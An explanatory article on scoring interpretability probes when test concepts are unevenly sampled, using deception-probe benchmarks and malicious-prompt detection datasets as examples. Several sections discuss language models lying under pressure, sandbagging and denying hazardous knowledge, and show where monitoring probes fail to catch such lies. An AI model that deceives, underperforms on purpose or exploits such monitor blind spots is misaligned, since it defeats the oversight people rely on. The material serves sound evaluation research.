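# Evaluating interpretability probes when test concepts are unevenly sampled

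## Probes and how their test data become uneven

An interpretability probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to detect whether a concept or behaviour is present in what the network is processing. The concept may be grammatical, such as verb tense, or related to safety, such as deception. Researchers judge a probe by its score on labelled test examples. Those examples seldom cover every concept of interest in equal numbers, so a single overall score can mostly reflect the probe's performance on the concept that accounts for most of them.

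### From activations to a yes or no

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. To train a probe on activations, researchers need texts labelled as positives, in which the concept is present, or negatives, in which it is absent. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) made labelled sets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy by having a language model write sentences in matched pairs. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while a woman only wants her followers to see something. The researchers ran every sentence through the model under study, recorded the activations and fitted a probe to them at each layer,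 without changing the model itself.

A linear probe, the usual kind, has one weight for each entry of the activation and computes a single number:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the activation, with d entries, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text as containing the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the weights geometrically, as setting the orientation of a hyperplane, a flat boundary that separates the positives' activations from the negatives' as far as the data allow.

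Many researchers find the weights with logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the scores, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, fit the labels as closely as possible. Abdelwahab and colleagues also map the score to that range, and count the concept as present above 0.5. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compute w more directly. They subtract the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives and scale the difference to length one. They put the threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores.

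Researchers also rely on a probe's test score for different purposes. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies that probed language models for linguistic knowledge and found that 74% used classifiers of this type. In such work, researchers use the score to estimate how well a model has learned a concept such as parts of speech. Safety researchers more often use it to judge whether a probe would work as a monitor, which runs alongside a model using little compute and raises an alarm when the model deceives.

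### Counting hits and mistakes

Suppose a researcher tests a probe for one concept on 200 texts, of which 40 contain the concept and 160 do not. Every text falls into one of four cells.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the text | 30 | 20 |
| Probe does not flag it | 10 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the probe classifies correctly ((30 + 140) / 200, or 85%). Recall is the share of positives, the texts containing the concept, that the probe flags (30 of 40, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives, the texts without the concept, that it flags (20 of 160, or 12.5%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain the concept (30 of 50, or 60%).

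Recall uses only the left column, and the false-positive rate uses only the right. Precision uses both, so it changes with the ratio of positives to negatives even if the probe's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. This matters a good deal for behaviours that are rare in use. Accuracy also uses both columns, and a rule that never flagged anything would reach 80% accuracy on this test set.

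### Few positives, many negatives

The table has four negatives for every positive, an example of the most familiar kind of unevenness. This imbalance usually arises because much of what people want to detect is uncommon in ordinary text or in a model's ordinary behavior.

How rare the positives are depends on the model and the material. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe for errors in individual steps of a model's medical reasoning, so the positives are the model's own mistakes. Errors make up 26.0% of the training data. They make up 36.4% of one test set, because the model often gets its questions wrong, and 22.1% of another, whose questions vary in difficulty. A more capable model would presumably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the probe would have fewer positives to detect.

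The imbalance can be much greater. In a probe evaluation on language models that call external tools, *PRISM* (2026) reports a case in which always giving the most frequent answer scores 99.92%, while the probe scores 93.83%. Fewer than one case in a thousand belonged to the smaller class under the weights used in that evaluation.

A test set with as many positives as negatives has often been balanced deliberately. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which uses probes to study invented citations, describes discarding examples until the two classes are at 1:1 in both the training and test data, so that a probe cannot gain accuracy by always giving the majority answer. Abdelwahab and colleagues got the same balance by keeping only pairs whose two sentences had opposite labels. They also wanted to watch a concept come and go over a longer text, so they had a language model write 32-sentence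 stories with the concept in just two sentences. Each concept was therefore present in half of the paired sentences and in one of every sixteen story sentences.

### Many examples of one concept, few of another

A test set can have balanced classes and still consist mostly of one concept. Deception is a good example because researchers have built separate test sets for different ways of lying. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten of these sets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The smallest, in which the model plays out a fictional scenario with an incentive to lie, has 54 examples. The largest, in which the model can lie to prevent harm, has 1,136. If pooled, the ten sets would contain 3,134 examples, more than half of them from the two largest sets.

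The sets also differ widely in difficulty. Natarajan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Their baseline probe reached 0.984 on a set of 560 examples in which the model tries to convince a user of something. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set of 204 examples in which the model comes under pressure to lie about facts it knows.

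These sets differ in size partly because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. The answers came from the model under study, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so the sets could contain only lies that the model produced. In the convincing game, it produced 397 dishonest answers and 163 honest ones. Researchers can quickly collect many examples of a lie that a model produces readily, but a lie that it mostly refuses to produce takes many attempts per example, and researchers tend to stop when they have enough examples to report a result.

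Templates also add bulk to test data. Once a researcher has a sentence pattern with slots to fill, producing another thousand examples takes almost no effort, and each near-copy counts as a full example in the score. To vary their examples, Abdelwahab and colleagues took 30,000 sentence patterns from old books and changed the setting (sports, politics, music and so on) every five examples. Their method still produced 8,296 examples for investigation and 15,350 for envy. Mosscap, a public collection of about 224,000 attempts to coax a secret password out of a chatbot, is far more repetitive. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran the attempts he used under a single standing instruction with a single password.

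### An uneven mix inside the positives or the negatives

Fomin's main test bed has a less visible problem. He wanted probes that recognise malicious prompts, so he merged 18 public datasets into a pool of about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The two classes are nearly balanced, but the malicious prompts mix quite different attacks. Based on the sizes Fomin lists, about half of them come from datasets of indirect injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web tool's output, and about 2% come from the two datasets of plain harmful requests.

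Fomin trained a probe on all datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Because the probe catches some kinds of attack better than others, any overall recall for "malicious prompts" depends on how many examples each source contributed.

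The negatives have the same weakness, but people check for it less often, perhaps because "benign" sounds like a single category. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and 17.4% of the emails in the Enron corpus. The probe would therefore look almost free of false alarms if all the negatives came from Dolly, and unusable for many purposes if they all came from Enron.

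The proportions of a merged dataset depend largely on size caps. Extracting activations takes computing time, so researchers take at most a fixed number of examples from each source and include smaller sources whole. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000. Mosscap, a set of password-extraction prompts, reached that cap, while HarmBench had only 400 prompts, a ratio of 25 to 1. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses several of the same datasets with a cap of 2,000, which makes the ratio 5 to 1. Neither ratio is an estimate of how common password extraction is. Without a cap, the ratio would have been 560 to 1.

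Very small sources may not be tested separately. *Latent Undertow* (2026) includes one dataset with 114 examples and another with 25, and merges each into a larger dataset when its evaluation leaves out one source at a time. Official test splits, which come with a dataset, also have no standard size. Among the six that Fomin used, the largest has 27,728 examples (including a small addition) and the smallest has 116.

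Whether a group of examples counts as a concept or a subtype depends on the claim being made. Jailbreaks are a subtype in a claim about malicious prompts in general, but they are the concept in a claim about jailbreaks, where roleplay tricks and foreign-language tricks are subtypes. Palit and colleagues faced this choice with truthfulness. Simple factual probes often rely on one topic, such as geography, so the researchers drew 5,000 true and 5,000 false statements from a pool of counterfactuals, facts about cities, and translations between Spanish and English. They then traced which of the model's internal features drove the probe's score, and one of the most informative features responded to place names. One topic still had a disproportionate influence on the probe, even though the classes were equal and the kinds of statement were deliberately mixed.

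### Five concepts and one score

In an invented example, a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 examples from five concepts, A to E, which might be five types of lie. Half of each concept's examples are positive, so the classes are balanced throughout.

| Concept | Examples | Positives | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 400 | 760 | 95% |
| B | 50 | 25 | 35 | 70% |
| C | 50 | 25 | 33 | 66% |
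| D | 50 | 25 | 30 | 60% |
| E | 50 | 25 | 27 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 885 | 88.5% |

The headline accuracy, with every example counting equally, is 88.5%.

The purpose of testing a probe on these 1,000 examples is to estimate how it would do on a larger population of cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two quantities that are often both called accuracy. As ExecutiveGov summarised the distinction, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The paper is about benchmarks for AI systems, but the distinction applies directly to probes. The probe's benchmark accuracy on the 1,000 examples is exactly 88.5%.

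To use the 88.5% as an estimate, the researcher has to specify a population, such as the conversations a monitor will screen next month or all the ways a given model can lie. The figure is a fair guide to a population in which four out of five cases belong to concept A and half of all cases are positive. If A has 800 examples only because a template made them easy to generate, and the other concepts have 50 each because the researcher ran out of time, there is little reason to expect such a population outside the test set.

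## Averaging over examples or over concepts

The 88.5% counts every test example equally, so concept A, with 800 of the 1,000 examples, gets four-fifths of the weight. A researcher could instead calculate the probe's accuracy on each of the five concepts and average the results, which gives 69% on the same examples.

### The two formulas

Suppose a test set has N examples covering K concepts. Concept k has n_k examples, a share s_k = n_k / N of the total, and the probe's accuracy on them is a_k.

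example-weighted average = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_K a_K

concept-weighted average = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K) / K

Other names for these are the micro-average and the macro-average. The example-weighted average is simply all correct answers divided by all examples, because s_k a_k is the number of correct answers on concept k divided by N. In the running example:

example-weighted: 0.80 × 95% + 0.05 × (70% + 66% + 60% + 54%) = 76% + 12.5% = 88.5%

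concept-weighted: (95% + 70% + 66% + 60% + 54%) / 5 = 69%

Researchers can average recall or AUROC across concepts in the same two ways.

### Where the gap comes from

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the gap between the averages:

gap = (s₁ − 1/K)a₁ + (s₂ − 1/K)a₂ + … + (s_K − 1/K)a_K

Each bracket is the concept's share of the examples minus the share it would have in an even test set, here one fifth.

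| Concept | Share | Share minus 1/5 | Accuracy | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.60 | 95% | +57.0 points |
| B | 0.05 | −0.15 | 70% | −10.5 points |
| C | 0.05 | −0.15 | 66% | −9.9 points |
| D | 0.05 | −0.15 | 60% | −9.0 points |
| E | 0.05 | −0.15 | 54% | −8.1 points |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0 | | +19.5 points |

The bracketed terms always sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every accuracy leaves the gap unchanged. A probe with 75% accuracy on every concept therefore has no gap, however uneven the test set. The gap equals K times the covariance between a concept's share and the probe's accuracy on it. It is positive when concepts with more test examples tend to be easier for the probe, and negative when they tend to be harder.

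The probe's accuracy on concepts B to E averages 62.5%. If it also scored 62.5% on A, both averages would be 62.5%, even though A supplies 80% of the data. If it guessed on A and scored 50%, it would get 525 of the 1,000 examples right. The example-weighted average would then be 52.5% and the concept-weighted average 60%, so oversampling A would make the probe look worse.

The large concept may tend to be easier than the others. If the training data have the same uneven mix as the test data, the probe was trained on far more examples of A than of any other concept, and examples made from a template resemble one another. But the deception results below include a clear exception.

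### The question behind each average

The right average depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The example-weighted average measures how often the probe is right on data with the same mix of concepts as the test set, while the concept-weighted average measures how well it does on a concept drawn from the list with equal probability.

If a monitor's traffic has the same mix of examples as the test set, 69% is far too low a forecast of the probe's performance. But the claim that the probe detects lying in general is about kinds of lie, and 88.5% is poor support for it when the probe scores 70% or less on four of the five kinds.

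Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make a similar argument about medical data in *Model validation in machine learning*. A model tested on mixed records from several hospitals may work well at those hospitals, but the test cannot support a claim about a new hospital unless the researchers withhold whole hospitals from training. Even then, they caution, three hospitals give three useful experiments and cannot characterise all hospitals. Similarly, the 69% describes performance on the five kinds of lie tested, and it predicts performance on a sixth only if the sixth is much like them.

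Equal weights are a choice too, and a researcher who knows what a monitor will face can choose others to match.

### The same lie types on three models

Real deception tests show gaps in both directions. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes on transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by open models (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). In the training transcripts, the model was asked whether a simple statement was true, and it either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie.

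Two of these involve a user who states a harmful aim. In "knowledge denial", the user asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model lies by saying it doesn't. In "wrong choice", the user asks for the answer, and the model picks a different option from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the "convincing game", the model claims to be the opposite of what it says it is when asked neutrally.

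The probes were small nonlinear neural networks that took the reply's text, its word probabilities and activations from six layers as input. Logistic regression, which is linear, did about as well on the type of lie used for training. The AUROCs below are for probes trained on 3,000 transcripts using all six layers.

| Model | Lie type | Lies | Honest replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Knowledge denial | 139 | 2,000 | 0.559 |
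| Llama 70B | Wrong choice | 134 | 2,000 | 0.492 |
| Llama 70B | Convincing game | 167 | 100 | 0.806 |
| Mistral 24B | Knowledge denial | 697 | 1,661 | 0.678 |
| Mistral 24B | Wrong choice | 195 | 697 | 0.471 |
| Qwen 72B | Knowledge denial | 571 | 2,000 | 0.870 |
| Qwen 72B | Wrong choice | 374 | 2,000 | 0.743 |

Both averages follow from these figures. (The example-weighted average here is a weighted mean of separate AUROCs. Pooling all the replies and computing a single AUROC would give a different number, because it would also compare lies of one type with honest replies of another.)

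| Model | Example-weighted | Concept-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Knowing that a test is uneven isn't enough to predict which average will be higher. Weighting by examples lowers the score on Llama, because the two large sets are the hard ones, and raises it on Mistral, because the larger set is the easier one. Qwen's two sets are similar in size, so the averages agree even though the AUROCs differ by 0.13.

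For Llama, an example-weighted average also depends on which examples are counted. The convincing game has by far the fewest replies of the three sets but the most lies. Weighting Llama's AUROCs by the number of lies gives 0.63, slightly above the concept-weighted average. Recall depends only on the positives, so an example-weighted recall over these three sets would give the most weight to the convincing game, while an example-weighted false-positive rate would come almost entirely from the other two.

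### Weighting can change how large an improvement looks

Natarajan and colleagues average over ten deception sets, giving each set equal weight. Their baseline probe has a mean AUROC of 0.689. They also trained probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. When they picked the best of these probes for each set after seeing the results, the mean was 0.797. This figure is best read as an upper bound, since nobody choosing a probe in advance would have those results.

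For five of the sets, they discuss both scores individually.

| Set | Examples | Baseline probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 560 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Lying about known facts | 204 | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Doubling down on such lies | 204 | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 201 | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation | 125 | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Example-weighted average | | 0.74 | 0.84 |
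| Concept-weighted average | | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Here the largest set is the easiest, so the example-weighted average is higher for both probes. It also makes the benefit of targeting look smaller, 0.10 instead of 0.14, because the baseline was already close to perfect on the convincing game, which has 43% of the examples. A team deciding whether targeted probes are worth the trouble could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which average it uses.

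These five sets leave out the largest of the ten, in which the model can lie to prevent harm. That set has 36% of all the examples, so it would get 36% of the weight in an example-weighted average over the full collection. Natarajan and colleagues list 1,136 examples for it, but their breakdown of 878 honest and 22 deceptive adds up to 900. If the 22 is right, the largest set has the fewest lies of any, and its AUROC is calculated from very few positives.

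### Splitting and merging concepts

An obvious objection to the concept-weighted average is that somebody has to decide what counts as one concept. Suppose a researcher divides concept A into four equal parts, perhaps by topic. There are now eight concepts, and the average rises from 69% to 79%:

(4 × 95% + 70% + 66% + 60% + 54%) / 8 = 78.75%

The probe and its answers have not changed. Leaving A whole and merging B to E into one category called "other lies" also gives 78.75%, since the merged category has an accuracy of 62.5%. Splitting E into five equal parts lowers the average to 62%. The example-weighted average stays at 88.5% however the examples are grouped. The concept-weighted average equals this figure when all 1,000 examples belong to one concept or when each example is its own concept.

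Real test collections have this problem. Five of the ten sets used by Natarajan and colleagues are parts of MASK, a benchmark of lies told under pressure, so MASK gets half the weight in their mean. Two of those parts, lying about known facts and doubling down on such lies, are arguably one kind of lie at two stages of a conversation. Counting them as one concept and averaging their AUROCs would raise the baseline's concept-weighted average over the five sets above from 0.66 to 0.70.

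Sometimes the way examples are divided into test sets barely changes the mean. Goyal and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.67 on new types of lie, giving equal weight to eleven combinations of model and test set. Three of these combinations use a subset of the knowledge-denial replies, so some replies count twice. Without those three combinations, the mean is 0.68.

For a single model, however, the same choice can matter a lot. The subset contains only replies in which the model denies knowing the answer, some honestly and some falsely. In the full set, many honest replies are a plain "yes", so a probe can score well by telling a yes from a no. Restricting Qwen's replies to denials lowers the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.624. Using the subset in place of the full set would lower Qwen's concept-weighted average from 0.81 to 0.68.

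The best reply to this objection is to settle the list of concepts before testing. A researcher who divides the concepts after seeing the results can choose between 62% and 79%, even unintentionally. Baygin and colleagues likewise want researchers to define the target population and the prediction task before splitting the data. Settling the list early does not make it a good one, and two careful researchers may still draw up different lists. But each will have committed to a view of what the probe should detect, and readers can disagree with it. The example-weighted average does not avoid the problem either, since its weights depend on how many examples of each concept somebody happened to collect.

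### Small concepts carry a lot of weight

The concept-weighted average is also noisier when some concepts have few examples. One more correct answer on E raises E's accuracy by 2 points and the concept-weighted average by 0.4. One more correct answer on A raises the average by only 0.025 points, a sixteenth as much. If E had ten examples instead of 50, a single answer would move the average by 2 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two probes with similar scores.

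Requiring a minimum number of examples per concept can change what the average covers, because the concepts that fall below the minimum are often those that are hard to elicit. Liars' Bench leaves Google's Gemma 27B out of both harm-related sets because the model produced fewer than 100 lies. In the tests by Goyal and colleagues, the convincing game is therefore Gemma's only new type of lie, with an AUROC of 0.793. Gemma's lies seem much easier to detect than Llama's, whose concept-weighted average is 0.62, but Llama's AUROC on the convincing game alone is 0.806. Comparisons between models or between probes need to use the same concepts.

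Collecting more examples of a concept that has few is usually better than dropping it. If that is impossible, the researcher can report the concept's score separately, along with the number of examples, and leave it out of the average.

### What an average can hide

Publishing the score for each concept answers much of both objections, because readers can then regroup the concepts or discount those with few examples. It also reveals failures that no average would show.

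In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a logistic-regression probe on four of the benchmark's lie types, using activations from Mistral 24B. The probe's training data included fabrications (direct factual lies). Its mean AUROC across the four types and two layers, weighted equally, is 0.47. This average suggests that the probe learned nothing useful about lying, but the results at the deeper layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, look quite different.

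| Lie type | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.84 | 99% |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
| Wrong choice | 0.31 | 76% |
| Knowledge denial | 0.13 | 0% |

An AUROC of 0.13 is a long way from guessing. It means that an honest reply outscores a lie 87% of the time, so the probe separates the two well but in the wrong direction. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a direction from straightforward fabrications that runs the opposite way when a model denies hazardous knowledge. The average combines this reversal with a good result on the convincing game and comes out near chance. (Goyal and colleagues found no convincing-game transcripts by Mistral in the released benchmark, so another model may have written the replies in the first row.)

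The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained reached 0.678 on knowledge denial, also with Mistral's activations. How hard a concept is therefore depends partly on the probe and its training data. A test set of mostly knowledge denials would raise the example-weighted score of one of these probes and lower that of the other, so uneven sampling can distort a comparison even when both probes are tested on the same examples.

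An average can also conceal a failure on the concept that matters most. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to each keep one of five words secret, then trained activation oracles on those models' activations. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and averaging works the same way for them as for linear probes. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle named the secret word 71% of the time when its training had involved a different word, and 35% of the time when it had involved the same one. An equal-weight average over the five words would be about 64%, which hides the fact that the oracle is worst at reading the model it was trained on.

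### Five hundred concepts of similar size

Researchers can avoid most of the gap between the two averages by building a test set with about the same number of examples for each concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 concepts, with 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for each. A language model wrote the positive examples, so concepts that are rare in ordinary text did not end up with fewer of them. The negative test examples included passages that use a related word in a different sense.

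Wu and colleagues computed an AUROC for each of the 500 concepts and then averaged them. Each concept has nearly the same share of the examples, so every bracket in the gap formula is close to zero, and weighting by examples would give almost the same result. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, the linear probe scored 0.940. The simpler difference-of-averages method, which Palit and colleagues also used, scored 0.942, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to break activations into many separate features, scored 0.695.

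The two objections also apply less to AxBench. It uses 500 concepts, so a few unlucky answers on one of them barely change the mean. It also samples those concepts from an existing list of about 16,000 descriptions of what autoencoder features respond to, rather than choosing them to suit the probes. The mean is therefore a reasonable estimate for the rest of that list, whereas four or ten kinds of lie, taken from whatever test sets exist, are a much weaker basis for a claim about deception as a whole.

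The list still determines what a "typical concept" is. Wu and colleagues say that the list's automatically written descriptions lean towards individual words and often miss more abstract ideas. A mean of 0.94 on such concepts is weak evidence of how well a probe detects something like deception. Each concept also contributes only one five-hundredth of the mean, so a probe could drop from 0.94 to guessing on any one of them and the mean would fall by less than 0.001.

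## Scoring a single concept when positives are rare

Each of the five concepts in the running example has as many positives as negatives, so random guessing gets about half the answers right. Most behaviours that a monitor is meant to detect are much rarer. When positives are rare, the usual measures can give the same probe very different scores, and some give excellent scores to a probe whose alarms are mostly false.

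### Four scores for the same probe

Suppose a researcher tests a probe for one concept on 10,000 texts, of which 200 (2%) contain the concept. The probe has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the text | 180 | 490 |
| Probe does not flag it | 20 | 9,310 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The probe classifies 9,490 texts correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. A rule that always answers "absent" would get 98%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. The probe's balanced accuracy is (90% + 95%) / 2, or 92.5%, while the "absent" rule's is 50%.

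Precision is much less flattering. Only 180 of the 670 flagged texts contain the concept, so precision is 0.27 and nearly three alarms in four are false. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + misses) = 360 / (360 + 490 + 20) = 0.41

Now suppose the researcher raises the threshold, so that recall drops to 0.60 and the false-positive rate to 0.005.

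| | Original threshold | Higher threshold | Always "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 98.7% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 79.8% | 50% |
| Precision | 0.27 | 0.71 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0 |

Raising the threshold improves accuracy and F1 but makes balanced accuracy much worse, because the measures weight the two kinds of error differently. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Balanced accuracy divides the misses by 200 and the false alarms by 9,800, so one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms. The higher threshold removes 441 false alarms and adds 60 misses, or about seven false alarms avoided per extra miss. That ratio is high enough to raise accuracy, but balanced accuracy rises only when the ratio is above 49.

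Neither weighting of misses against false alarms is based on the harm those errors would do in use. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to this in medicine in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Choosing a threshold to maximise the sum of recall and accuracy on negatives, which also maximises balanced accuracy, amounts to flagging every case whose probability exceeds the prevalence, here 2%. They want doctors to base the threshold on the consequences of errors instead. For example, operating whenever the probability of a malignant tumour is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. A team running a monitor could similarly ask how many innocent conversations it is willing to read to catch one lie. If the answer is five, the higher threshold is the better choice, even though balanced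 accuracy drops by almost 13 points.

F1 also implies a trade-off between false positives and missed positives, but that trade-off changes with the probe. Flagging one more text raises F1 only if the chance that the text contains the concept is more than half the current F1, which is about 21% at the original threshold and 33% at the higher one. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should have its best expected value when a model outputs the true probabilities, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither requirement.

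F1 does have one practical advantage for rare concepts, because its formula leaves out true negatives. It stays low if most of the probe's alarms are false, however many easy texts the probe correctly ignores. Balanced accuracy can still be high in that case. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a system's usefulness, because even a low false-positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

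### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for weaknesses of this kind. Researchers use these measures to score short descriptions of what activates a single neuron or other unit of a network. For a description such as "pets", they compare the neuron's activity on a set of inputs with labels that show where the concept occurs. If the neuron responds to all pets and nothing else, "pets" should score higher than "dogs", which is too narrow, and "animals", which is too broad.

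Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests from this idea. Both start with a neuron and the labels of the concept that fits it. In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they turn randomly chosen negatives into positives until the concept is about twice as common, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score. They count a drop only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passes if the score drops for more than 90% of units in every test.

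They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The simulated neurons were active on between 0.01% and about 50% of inputs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score dropped.

| Measure | Missing labels: real units | Missing labels: simulated | Extra labels: real units | Extra labels: simulated | Passes |
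|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60.0% | 70.4% | 69.7% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 100% | 53.7% | 60.0% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | Yes |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60.0% | No |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | Yes |

Correlation, cosine similarity and intersection over union also passed. Intersection over union always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Recall failed completely on extra labels, since a broader concept still covers everything the neuron responds to. Precision failed on missing labels because the neuron still responds to everything a narrower concept covers.

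Oikarinen and colleagues also worked out how much the score should drop for a simulated neuron as a function of γ, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active.

| Measure | Drop with missing labels | At γ = 2% | Drop with extra labels | At γ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | γ/2 | 0.01 | γ | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/4 | 0.25 | γ/(2(1 − γ)) | 0.01 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

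An example with 10,000 inputs shows why balanced accuracy drops only slightly. The neuron is active on 200 inputs, and the broader concept covers those 200 and 200 others. Accuracy is 100% on the active inputs and 98% on the 9,800 inactive ones, where the 200 errors fall, so balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 99%. Precision is only 0.5 because it compares the same 200 errors with the 400 inputs that the concept covers, instead of with all 9,800 negatives. When the concept is rarer, there are more negatives, so the same number of errors lowers balanced accuracy less.

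The threshold of 0.001 is lenient. Balanced accuracy passes at γ = 2%, because its drop of 0.01 is ten times the minimum, and it fails only when the neuron is active on less than about 0.2% of inputs. But a researcher who sees 99% on a real test has no perfect score to compare it with, and would be unlikely to suspect that the concept was twice as broad as it should be.

Because randomly added labels are an artificial way to broaden a concept, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They describe the results as essentially identical, which is true for F1 but not for balanced accuracy. The share of neurons whose F1 score dropped was 100% with random labels and 99.8% with real categories. For balanced accuracy, the share rose from 0% to 64.5%, which is still a failure but a much milder one. An ImageNet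 class covers about 0.1% of the images, so doubling it with random labels lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, which is below the minimum. A real broader category can be many times larger than the class, which makes the error easier to detect.

### What carries over to probes

These tests treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the concept labels as the prediction. For a probe, the labels are the truth and the probe's output is the prediction. Swapping the two turns misses into false alarms and vice versa. Accuracy and F1 treat both errors alike, so the tests' results for these two metrics also apply to probes.

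A probe's usual balanced accuracy corresponds to what Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse balanced accuracy". On real units, it passed the extra-labels test at 99.5% but failed the missing-labels test at 64.2%. Their own "balanced accuracy" has the same weakness, but it shows up in the extra-labels test. Deleting half the labels makes a neuron resemble a probe that flags too much, because the neuron is then active on twice as many inputs as the labels cover. If 2% of replies were lies, a probe that flagged every lie and an equal number of honest but nervous replies would have a balanced accuracy of about 99%.

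The good result for AUPRC is less secure. Oikarinen and colleagues call the result borderline when the roles are reversed, as they are for a probe. The score dropped for more than 95% of real units in both tests, but AUPRC failed on simulated neurons that were active about half the time.

One of the eight settings used a linear probe, trained to detect 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour, from an image model's activations. In that setting, 12 of the 18 measures passed both tests, including accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC, while AUPRC with the roles reversed failed the extra-labels test at 73.8%. Every attribute appeared in at least 5% of the images, so the result supports Oikarinen and colleagues' explanation that most failures come from the rarity of the concept. The formulas hold for a probe at any given prevalence, but the percentages depend on which concepts the researchers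 tested and how common they were.

Oikarinen and colleagues also stress that passing does not prove a measure good and failing does not make it useless for every purpose. In a separate comparison, they scored how well each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while F1 and the version of balanced accuracy used for probes both scored 0.81.

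### AUROC and the ratio of positives to negatives

AUROC needs no threshold because it compares scores directly. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate probes that detect a language model's mistakes when it calls external tools. The researchers ran 18 models on 750 tasks each and excluded models with an accuracy of 80% or less from the probe analysis. The remaining models still made mistakes at different rates, so the share of positives varied between them. The researchers consider AUROC reliable for comparing these models because class imbalance does not affect it.

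This follows from the definition, since comparing one random positive with one random negative doesn't depend on how many examples each class has. If the researcher in the example above randomly discarded 9,600 of the 9,800 negatives, the expected AUROC would be the same, but the estimate would be noisier.

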